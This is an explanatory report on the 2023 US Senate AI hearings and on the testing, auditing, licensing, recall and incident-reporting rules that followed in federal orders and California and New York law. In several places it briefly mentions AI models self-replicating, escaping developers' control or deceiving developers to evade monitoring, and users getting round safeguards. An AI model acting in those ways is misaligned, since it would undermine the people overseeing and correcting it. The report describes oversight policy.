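# Pre-deployment testing, auditing and recall of AI models: what the US Senate was asked for in 2023 and what followed

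## What the witnesses asked the Senate for in 2023

Governments can use pre-deployment testing, auditing and recall to control the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. In an audit, someone other than the developer examines a model, its tests or the developer's safety practices. A recall takes a product off the market or compels its maker to repair it. Governments have long used such powers on cars, aircraft and medicines. In 2023 six witnesses, two of them the heads of leading AI companies, told a United States Senate subcommittee how far Congress should extend these powers to AI.

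The models at issue were mainly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a program gets its behaviour from training, not from instructions written line by line. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, known as parameters or weights, until the program predicts text well, but its makers cannot tell from those numbers what it will do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the six witnesses, wrote in his *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that engineers can inspect every part of these systems and still fail to understand them. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous therefore has to test it. Much of the argument in 2023 was about who should do the testing and what should happen when a model fails. It centred on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

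### The hearings and the companies' promises

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law in 2023, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. At a hearing, witnesses give sworn evidence and answer senators' questions. The record may inform a bill, but the hearing itself does not make law. According to the July volume of the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal opened by saying that he meant to get from general principles to enforceable laws. Both senators repeatedly brought up social media, where they thought Congress had talked for years and done nothing.

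On 16 May 2023 the subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM. On 25 July it heard from Russell; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who helped develop the methods these systems rely on.

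On 21 July, four days before the July hearing, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included testing their models by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly, and working on watermarks that identify AI-made content. Blumenthal thanked the president for the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

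Russell objected that the companies' promises were vague. They had named several kinds of unacceptable behaviour but promised only to give them "significant attention". The claim to have red-teamed a model was also vague, because a company could truthfully make it whoever did the testing. Blumenthal said Anthropic had spent months working with biosecurity experts to look for ways its model might help someone make a biological weapon, while another company, as he understood it, had given much the same job to graduate students.

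The complaint about enforcement concerns the kind of legal instrument used. A company can abandon a voluntary promise whenever it chooses. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote and can take effect at once, but it can impose duties on a private company only where existing law gives the president or an agency that power, and the next president can revoke it. A statute, meaning an Act of Congress, can create new duties, penalties and agencies, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Much of what the witnesses wanted needed a statute. Without one, for instance, it is hard to require every frontier developer to hold a licence.

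### Test, audit, licence, recall

Tests, audits, licences and recalls serve different purposes, and a government can have one without the others. Blumenthal and Amodei, however, both spoke of "testing and auditing" as a pair.

A test gives a trained model tasks to find out, for example, whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen or copy itself to another computer. The result doesn't block the model's release unless a rule attaches a consequence to it, such as a pass mark the model must reach first. An audit also examines the developer. An outsider checks whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether those tests were any good, and whether the company follows its safety procedures in practice.

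A licence is official permission that a developer must hold before building or releasing certain models. The authority that grants licences can also refuse or revoke them, so a government can block a release. A recall applies to a particular model that is already in use and has turned out to be unsafe, whereas losing a licence can close a business.

A recall's effect depends on where the model runs. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can alter it or cut off a user. As Amodei pointed out to the senators in July, developers have no such control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters they have published for anyone to copy.

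### The requests of May

Altman made the fullest request of the first hearing, when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for a few concrete reforms in plain English. The May volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records Altman's answer. He asked for a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, such as whether a model can replicate itself and escape from its developer's computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then audit whether the model met the stated thresholds.

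Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Altman on where the line would fall. Altman said the easiest rule would use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That number is simple to define, but the threshold would have to change as developers learn to get more out of the same computing power. Altman preferred to define the line by what a model can do, and gave two examples offhand: the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and the ability to help create new biological agents. A rule based on abilities is more closely tied to the danger but much harder to apply, because someone has to test the model to find out whether it has them.

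Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the licensing scheme was meant for more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time. OpenAI's own products of May 2023 would apparently have needed no licence. That does not make the request insincere, but the company asking for rules on future models was the one then in the lead. Altman and Marcus both warned that heavy rules could keep small competitors out, so Altman wanted lighter treatment for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects.

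Marcus wanted something closer to the approval of medicines by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires a company to make a case for a new drug before selling it. He proposed a similar safety review before any AI product goes out to, say, 100 million people. The developer would have to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge the argument. Marcus was also the only witness in May to ask explicitly for a recall power. He said the agency should keep monitoring products after release, with "authority to call things back".

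Montgomery disagreed with both of them about what the law should regulate. IBM wanted what it called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the riskiest uses, and no rules for the technology itself. A company deploying AI in a high-risk use would have to assess its impact, show how the system performed in tests for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that it had done so. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. When Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether AI tools should require a licence, Montgomery said only "some of them, potentially".

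An advantage of regulating AI by its uses is that much of the regulatory system already exists, so regulators of particular fields can start work without waiting for Congress to create an agency. Hirono pointed out to Montgomery that the same general-purpose tool will write a joke for one person and help another with election fraud, so it is not obvious which use the regulator should examine. The approach works much better for a program that screens loan applications than for a chatbot. It works worst against the risk that a model will teach someone to make a weapon, since nobody declares that use in advance.

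### The requests of July

By July the companies had made their commitments, and Amodei's main proposal went beyond them. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he wrote that the commitments already bound some companies to run safety tests, but that legislation could require the tests for all models and require models to pass them before deployment. The second requirement is the larger change, because under the commitments a company could test a model, find something alarming and release it anyway without breaking any law.

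Amodei wanted the tests to begin well before release, at regular checkpoints during training, so that a developer could deal with a dangerous ability before training went further. The first tests would cover national security risks involving biology, cyberattacks and radiological materials. Tests for bias, privacy, child safety and a model's ability to escape control could follow within the same system. In oral evidence he added that outside parties and the government's own national security experts should do some of the testing. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, oversee the tests because it specializes in measurement. He also asked for funding for NIST, warning that the science of testing AI was in its infancy.

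Amodei wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts had convinced him that within two to three years AI systems might supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon, and he saw some chance that this would happen in 2024.

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) asked for a wider set of controls, some of which would apply earlier in a model's life. He proposed licences for companies and for people with access to highly capable systems, much as few people may fly a passenger jet. Developers would register any advanced model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would document their safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterwards, so that independent auditors could check it. Criminal law would restrict or prohibit developing as well as deploying systems with dangerous capabilities, so a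 company could commit an offence by building a model it never released. Bengio wanted the scrutiny to exceed that given to drugs, transport or nuclear power.

Russell, too, wanted licences for providers and a register, which would cover hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He did not think this especially burdensome, noting that a restaurant needs about ten permits and that some 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year. His evidence stood out for its proposals on systems already on sale. Russell proposed a list of unacceptable behaviours, among them self-replication, breaking into other computers, helping to make biological or chemical weapons and defaming real people. Any system that showed one of them would have to leave the market immediately, and its provider might be fined. He also wanted a termination obligation. Every provider would have to build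 in a mechanism that demonstrably shuts down the system and any copies it has made, and use it when, for instance, the system begins to replicate itself.

In his testimony, Russell recounted how ChatGPT had invented accusations against a law professor, an Australian mayor and an American radio host. Taken literally, his rule on defamation would have forced ChatGPT off the market that summer, and presumably competing chatbots with the same weakness too. Russell seems to have accepted this. He told the senators that developers might object that such errors are too hard to prevent, but that "This is no excuse."

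Amodei supported recall as a backstop for imperfect tests. Blumenthal asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a means of shutting a system down. Amodei agreed, and added that developers would probably, at least once, test a model, conclude that it was safe and turn out to be wrong. There had to be a way to recall or modify the model when that happened. For Russell, recall was also a way to change what companies do beforehand, since a company that stands to lose its market has a reason to pay for safety research.

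The July witnesses agreed most readily on incident reporting, though none of them had made it a main point. Blumenthal said that aviation has a system for reporting accidents and incidents, whereas an AI company that discovered something alarming had no duty to tell anyone. He asked whether the law should require such reports. All three nodded, and Amodei said he saw no important trade-off with innovation. Russell added that a compulsory recall depends on reporting, because the authority has to learn of the fault first.

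### Where the witnesses differed

The table sets out what each witness asked for or accepted, in the written testimonies and under questioning.

| Witness | Tests before release | Outside audit | Licence | Recall | Who should oversee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes, with a required pass | Yes | Yes, revocable, above a capability threshold | Not requested | New agency |
| Marcus | Yes, a review like the FDA's | Yes, by independent scientists | Yes, on the strength of a safety case | Yes | New agency at Cabinet level |
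| Montgomery | Impact assessments for high-risk uses | Not requested | "Potentially", for some tools | Not requested | Mainly existing regulators |
| Amodei | Yes, with a required pass, and during training too | Yes | Not requested | Yes, under questioning | NIST suggested; neutral on a new agency |
| Bengio | Yes, with safety analysis before training as well | Yes | Yes, for companies and individuals | Not a separate request; bans under criminal law | A single agency |
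| Russell | Yes, with the burden of proof on the provider | Yes, by third parties | Yes, with registration | Yes, immediate, possibly with fines | New agency |

Nearly all the witnesses wanted testing, but they disagreed about the rest, including the burden of proof, which the table does not show clearly enough. Russell held that a provider must show that its system meets the safety criteria before selling it, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it." Marcus's safety case rests on the same idea. Amodei's scheme also requires developers to meet a standard before release, but a model that passes the prescribed tests may be released even if they missed a dangerous ability. When tests are poor, Russell's rule makes the company wait, while a fixed set of tests may leave the public exposed to the risk.

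Russell acknowledged that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity as a whole. His list of forbidden behaviours was a minimum, and a system could comply with it and still be capable of harm.

The witnesses also disagreed about the drawbacks of strict rules. Amodei, whose company sells AI models, accepted that they might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development and that this might be necessary, though he hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to meet the standard. Russell denied that there was any real trade-off, arguing that a system that harms people is not good AI. Altman warned that regulation might slow American companies enough for China or someone else to move ahead.

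Russell argued for an agency because the field changes too fast for Congress to pass a new law each time. The European Union had needed to add a section on large language models to its AI Act because the first drafters had not foreseen them. Bengio wanted a single agency so that the country could speak to other governments with one voice. Amodei told Hawley that he was "very agnostic" between a new agency and wider powers for existing ones, so long as it happened fast. Montgomery first told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed. Later in the Senate Judiciary Committee's May record, she conceded to Senator Chris Coons of Delaware that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and to Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine the need for a specialised body.

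The two senators who ran the hearings had doubts about relying on an agency. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they are supposed to watch, and suggested that Congress let injured people sue AI companies. Lawsuits can deter, but they generally begin after someone has been harmed, so they are poorly suited to the biological attacks that worried Amodei. Blumenthal did not object to an agency in principle, but he feared that companies would "run circles" around one without money or scientists. By July he had decided that some regulatory body was necessary, and the rules he was considering included licensing for high-risk development, as well as independent testing and auditing. He and Hawley included these ideas in a legislative framework that September.

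To grant these requests, a government would have to do several interdependent jobs. It would have to learn what companies are building, because it cannot test a model it does not know exists, and hear about it when something goes wrong. It would need tests, a decision about which results count as failure, and a public body with the staff, access and mandate to run the tests. Outsiders would have to audit the developers, since a model's test results are little evidence of how a company stores the model or whether it follows its own safety rules. The government would need the power to block a dangerous model's release, by refusing a licence or issuing an order. It would also need a way to get a released model off the market, because some dangerous models will pass their tests, as Amodei told the senators to expect.

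## Making developers report what they build and what goes wrong

A company can train a frontier model inside data centres without outsiders knowing, and its staff may use the finished model for months before customers hear of it. A government that wants to test models before release therefore has to rely on developers to report what they are building. It also needs them to report when a released model fails, because the developer will often see the evidence first.

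From January 2024 to January 2025, the US federal government required developers of the largest models to report on their training runs. State laws later required developers to report failures.

### What should trigger a report

A reporting law has to define which developers it covers. Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer has to work out roughly how many operations a training run will take in order to plan it, and has to buy or rent the machines beforehand. The developer can therefore report a model to the government before training it.

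Altman had preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. With such a threshold in a reporting law, whether the government learned of a model at all would depend on the developer's own tests, and the report would come too late to warn of a planned training run.

Company size is easy to check against accounts, and a size threshold spares small firms the paperwork. But a threshold based on revenue misses a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing. Reporting based on how a model is used, as in the kind of regulation Montgomery preferred, reveals little about a general-purpose model still in training, because nobody is using it yet.

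Lawmakers have mostly combined these triggers. The 2023 federal order paired a compute threshold with a definition of dangerous abilities. California and New York use compute to identify the models and revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

### What the 2023 order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the July hearing. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts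 to create biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities. This was sensible, because users sometimes get around safeguards, and someone who steals the weights can often train the safeguards away.

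Each company had to report its current and planned training activities and the physical and digital security around them. It had to say who owned and held the weights of its models and how it protected them. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests and describe what it had done in response. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, the company had to report the results of any tests it had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim wording left a gap, because a company that had never tested its model for self-replication had no result to report.

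Amodei had wanted models to have to pass tests, but Section 4.2 did not require this. A company could still release a model after an alarming result, as it could under the voluntary commitments, but it now had to share the result with the Commerce Department. Officials could then prepare defences or try to persuade the company to wait.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, a set of machines networked to work together, to report its existence, location and total computing power. This gave the government a partial check on developers, because a cluster of that size fills large buildings and is harder to hide than a training run. If its owner reported no training, officials could ask what the machines were for.

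The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. In the meantime the order set its own:

- For a general model, the duty applied above 10^26 operations of training compute. That is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.
- For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, it applied above 10^23 operations. The lower figure presumably reflects the fact that specialised biological models can be dangerous at a much smaller size.
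- For a cluster, it applied to machines in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Foreign developers can rent American computing power over the internet, so the order also told the Secretary to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The order relied on the Defense Production Act for the duties on American developers, but for the cloud reporting it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions in a declared emergency.

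### How large the thresholds are

A common rule of thumb estimates the training compute of a large language model from two numbers, its parameters and the tokens it is trained on. Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which a program splits text. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards, it performs about four more. So:

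training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. By Meta's published figures, it has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta trained one of the most capable open-weight models of its time with 38 per cent of the compute set as the order's threshold. On the compute test alone, Meta did not have to give the government the model's red-team results, even though anyone could download its weights. The order also covered companies that intended to build larger models, so Meta may still have had to report its plans.

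A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of that maximum because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At 40 per cent of the maximum, a typical figure for a well-run large project, the same cluster would take 29 days.

A cluster of this size would contain about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 of them. Running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, Meta's cluster would have reached 10^26 operations in about six months. So a developer could train a model above the model threshold on a cluster below the cluster threshold, and officials would have no hardware report to compare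 with what the developer told them.

The cluster reports were almost no help with biological models. A cluster just large enough to require reporting could perform 10^23 operations in under 17 minutes at full speed. A thousand H100 chips could do the same work in about three days, and many companies and some universities can get that many.

### The first reports and the quarterly rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning models of this kind. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, was in charge. The Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how complete or useful they were.

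On 11 September 2024 the bureau published a proposed rule to make the reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

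The bureau kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations and left biological models to a separate survey. It also settled some details that companies could otherwise have used to argue that they fell below a threshold. A multiplication combined with an addition would count as two operations. When calculating a cluster's speed, companies would have to exclude "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros in the arithmetic and lets chip makers advertise higher maximum speeds. The proposed definition of a cluster no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre, but it raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second.

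The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have had to report, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the compute threshold. The range is surprisingly wide given that the bureau had already surveyed the industry, though it may have been protecting confidential answers. The bureau estimated that reporting would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

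The hardware is fast enough for a large training run to start and finish between quarterly notices. If a company decided in late April to use a threshold-size cluster and started on 1 May, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations by the end of the month, six weeks before its next notice was due. Developers usually plan their largest runs much further ahead, so the six-month forecast would probably have included most of them.

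The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024 but had not made the rule final when President Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The proposed rule was meant to carry out section 4.2 of the revoked order, so it no longer had a purpose and never took effect. Biden's reporting system had lasted just under a year, counting from the first survey.

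### Was the order lawful, and was compute the right test?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure that industry could supply the military. Critics argued that it gave Biden no authority to supervise AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, called important sections of the order a significant overreach. It argued that the Act defines "national defense" narrowly, and that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible crises of supply and production, not as a general power to regulate a technology.

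The Bureau of Industry and Security based its proposed rule on the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to administer it. These powers expressly cover studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Because makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI, the bureau said it needed to know which companies were building advanced models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. It also wanted to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

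This answer is fairly strong for a survey, since the Act explicitly mentions industry studies. It is weaker for permanent reporting on the safety of products that companies sell mainly to civilians. The bureau's argument is strained because it had to present a public safety measure as a matter of military supply. Even on the bureau's reading, the power it relied on would have let it collect information but not make a developer pass a test. No court had ruled on the question when Trump revoked the order.

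The objections to compute thresholds are more technical than legal. Developers keep learning to get more ability out of the same number of operations, as Altman had warned the senators. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how quickly this can happen. It uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. Both models fell below the threshold, DeepSeek-V3 by a factor of about 30.

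Bengio told the July hearing that training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, but that anyone could adapt a published one to a harmful task very cheaply. He admitted that he did not know how to fix this, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. A threshold on training compute covers the company that built the original model, if the training run was large enough, but not the person who adapted it.

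Defenders of compute thresholds can accept these objections and still prefer them for reporting rules, where a threshold only determines which developers must submit information. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold loses some staff time but can still release the model. It is also hard to think of another trigger that works before training begins. The objections are stronger if a government uses compute to decide which models are safe to release, because a dangerous model below the threshold would then not be tested.

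Regularly updating the threshold helps only partly, because lowering it to catch efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3 would also catch many older and weaker ones. It would be better to also require developers of smaller models to report them if tests revealed a dangerous ability. Section 4.2's interim conditions included no such duty, although the Secretary of Commerce could have moved towards one when defining new conditions.

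### Reports of failures after release

The order's reports mainly concerned training, security and testing, and the government would not have learned from them promptly that a released model had hurt someone. The proposed rule came a little closer, because it would have let the bureau ask for other information about a model's safety and reliability, a topic not on the order's own list. But the bureau would have asked its questions after a quarterly notice, which is too slow for an emergency.

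All three witnesses in July 2023 agreed that companies should have to report serious incidents, and Russell said that this must come before any compulsory recall. Blumenthal added that in aviation such reports warn consumers, discourage companies from selling unsafe products and help the authorities to supervise. Amodei said that Anthropic was trying out a process for telling other AI companies about dangers it found. That can help a competitor fix the same weakness, but it leaves Anthropic free to decide what to share.

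California was the first state to put the idea into law for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill put broad duties on large models without being specific enough. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which bring the Act closer to California's law. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

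Both states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The total includes later rounds of training, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
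|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred |
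| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Maximum penalty, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Public summary | Yearly from 2027, anonymised | Yearly from 2028, anonymised |

New York's deadline is much shorter, and its wording gives a company less room to delay. The 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to believe that an incident has happened, so it cannot put off the report by taking weeks to reach a formal conclusion.

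The two states use the same narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, where "catastrophic" means that a single incident contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It also covers death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model or from unauthorized access to its weights. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

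Only the part of the definition about deception clearly covers near misses. If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Nor would it have to report that a customer had used its model to plan a biological attack that police then prevented. ChatGPT's false accusations against real people, which Russell described to the senators, fall far outside the definition. Aviation authorities learn a great deal from near misses, and AI regulators would lose much of that benefit under these laws.

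Other parts of the laws make up for some of this. In both states, large developers must send the authorities summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This covers some of the period before release, when outsiders know least. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, even if the danger has not yet caused harm. Both states will also accept incident reports from the public.

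A $1 million fine is small for any developer that counts as large, at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue. The original RAISE Act had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither law's civil penalty for failing to report applies to them. Each state's Attorney General must sue to collect a penalty.

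New York goes further than California in identifying developers. From January a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years and faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list is a more modest register than Bengio and Russell wanted, because the statement covers a company's owners, addresses and contacts but need not name its models. The office can add reporting requirements by rule, without a new Act.

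California leaves it to its legislature to change the law's definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour compute and revenue over tested ability, which is hard to know in advance or verify from outside. The legislature acknowledged in the Act that smaller companies' models might become dangerous later and require another law.

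Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Secrecy may make companies more candid, and some reports would be useful to an attacker. But secrecy also means these reports will not warn consumers as Blumenthal had hoped. The laws cover so few developers that an anonymised yearly summary may have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying them.

Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

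### Federal law and the states

The federal government has tried several times to limit such laws. A December 2025 executive order (White House, 2025) called for listing "onerous" state AI laws and referring some of them to a task force. The list was to include laws that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech and can also protect a company from having to speak. IAPP describes the order as an attempt to restrain the states through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding.

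An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act. California and New York both require large developers to publish a safety framework. The First Amendment argument looks stronger against that requirement than against a requirement to report incidents confidentially, since companies in other industries have long had to tell regulators about accidents.

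Congress can override state laws, and members of both chambers have considered doing so. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would also have overridden them. But in December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three federal bills on frontier AI, including one from Trahan, none of which would override stronger state laws.

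California and New York can each let developers comply with the state's incident-reporting rules by following federal ones, if the federal government adopts rules that are at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not required AI developers to report their training runs or their models' failures. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to tell the government about certain frontier models before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this disclosure as voluntary. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but this executive deadline does not create a statutory duty to report. A federal agency may still learn of a serious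 failure through California, where the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the federal government.

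## Testing a model before release and setting a pass mark

A government can learn from a developer's reports that a model exists and what the developer's own tests found. But officials cannot say whether the model is safe enough to release until someone decides which dangers to test for, how to test for them and which results count as a failure.

The procedure Amodei outlined to the senators would test models at checkpoints during training and again before release. He put national security first because he thought those dangers were severe and near. He left others to write the "certain standards" a model would have to meet. At the hearing he called the tests a scaffolding, meaning a regulator could start with one danger and add others later.

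The spacing of checkpoints affects how soon testing can reveal a dangerous ability. In September 2023, two months after the hearing, Anthropic published a policy of testing its models each time their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Ignoring that adjustment, a developer following this rule in a run of 10^26 operations would test at about 6 × 10^24, at 2.5 × 10^25 and at the end. Three quarters of the run, or about three weeks of a month-long run, would fall between the last two tests. If a dangerous ability appeared early in that period, nobody would notice until the run was over. Closer checkpoints would catch it sooner, but each one takes staff time, and half-trained models are hard to test because they do not yet follow instructions well.

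### How a test works

Before testing whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to specify how skilled the user is assumed to be. A model that lets a novice do what only specialists could do before creates a different danger from one that saves a specialist a few weeks, and a test for one danger may miss the other.

The testers then choose tasks. They cannot ask anyone to make a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as written questions, planning exercises or harmless laboratory work that calls for similar skills. Written questions are the cheapest. In April 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. They chose these problems because researchers learn to solve them mostly through experience, with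 little help from textbooks.

Next, the testers try to get the best performance they can from the model, a step called elicitation. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses every question will score zero even if it could have answered them. Testers therefore often use a version without this training. They give it software tools, let it try several times and have experts write its instructions. If they do this badly, they will underestimate the danger, because some users will work harder at elicitation after release than the testers did.

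A score means little without a baseline. Russell's testimony described an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots gave students worrying advice about pandemic pathogens within an hour. The experiment had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found with a search engine. The Virology Capabilities Test uses expert performance as its baseline. Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent on the test.

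Finally, someone sets a threshold and decides what to do if the model crosses it. The threshold should be set before the results are known, because a company that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to accept any score. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer may still be able to release it after retraining it or adding safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Any safeguards it relies on need a further test in which skilled people try to get round them.

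Results near a threshold are often ambiguous. In August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its coming model had critical cyberattack abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A pass mark therefore needs a rule for cases where testers can't tell whether a model is above the threshold. In those cases, the release is delayed if the developer must show that the model is below the threshold, but goes ahead if a regulator must show that it is above.

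### Biological risk and the forecast of 2023

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast about biological weapons ended between July 2025 and July 2026. He based the forecast on Anthropic's finding that 2023 systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a "substantial risk" that later systems would fill in the rest if developers did not put suitable safeguards in place.

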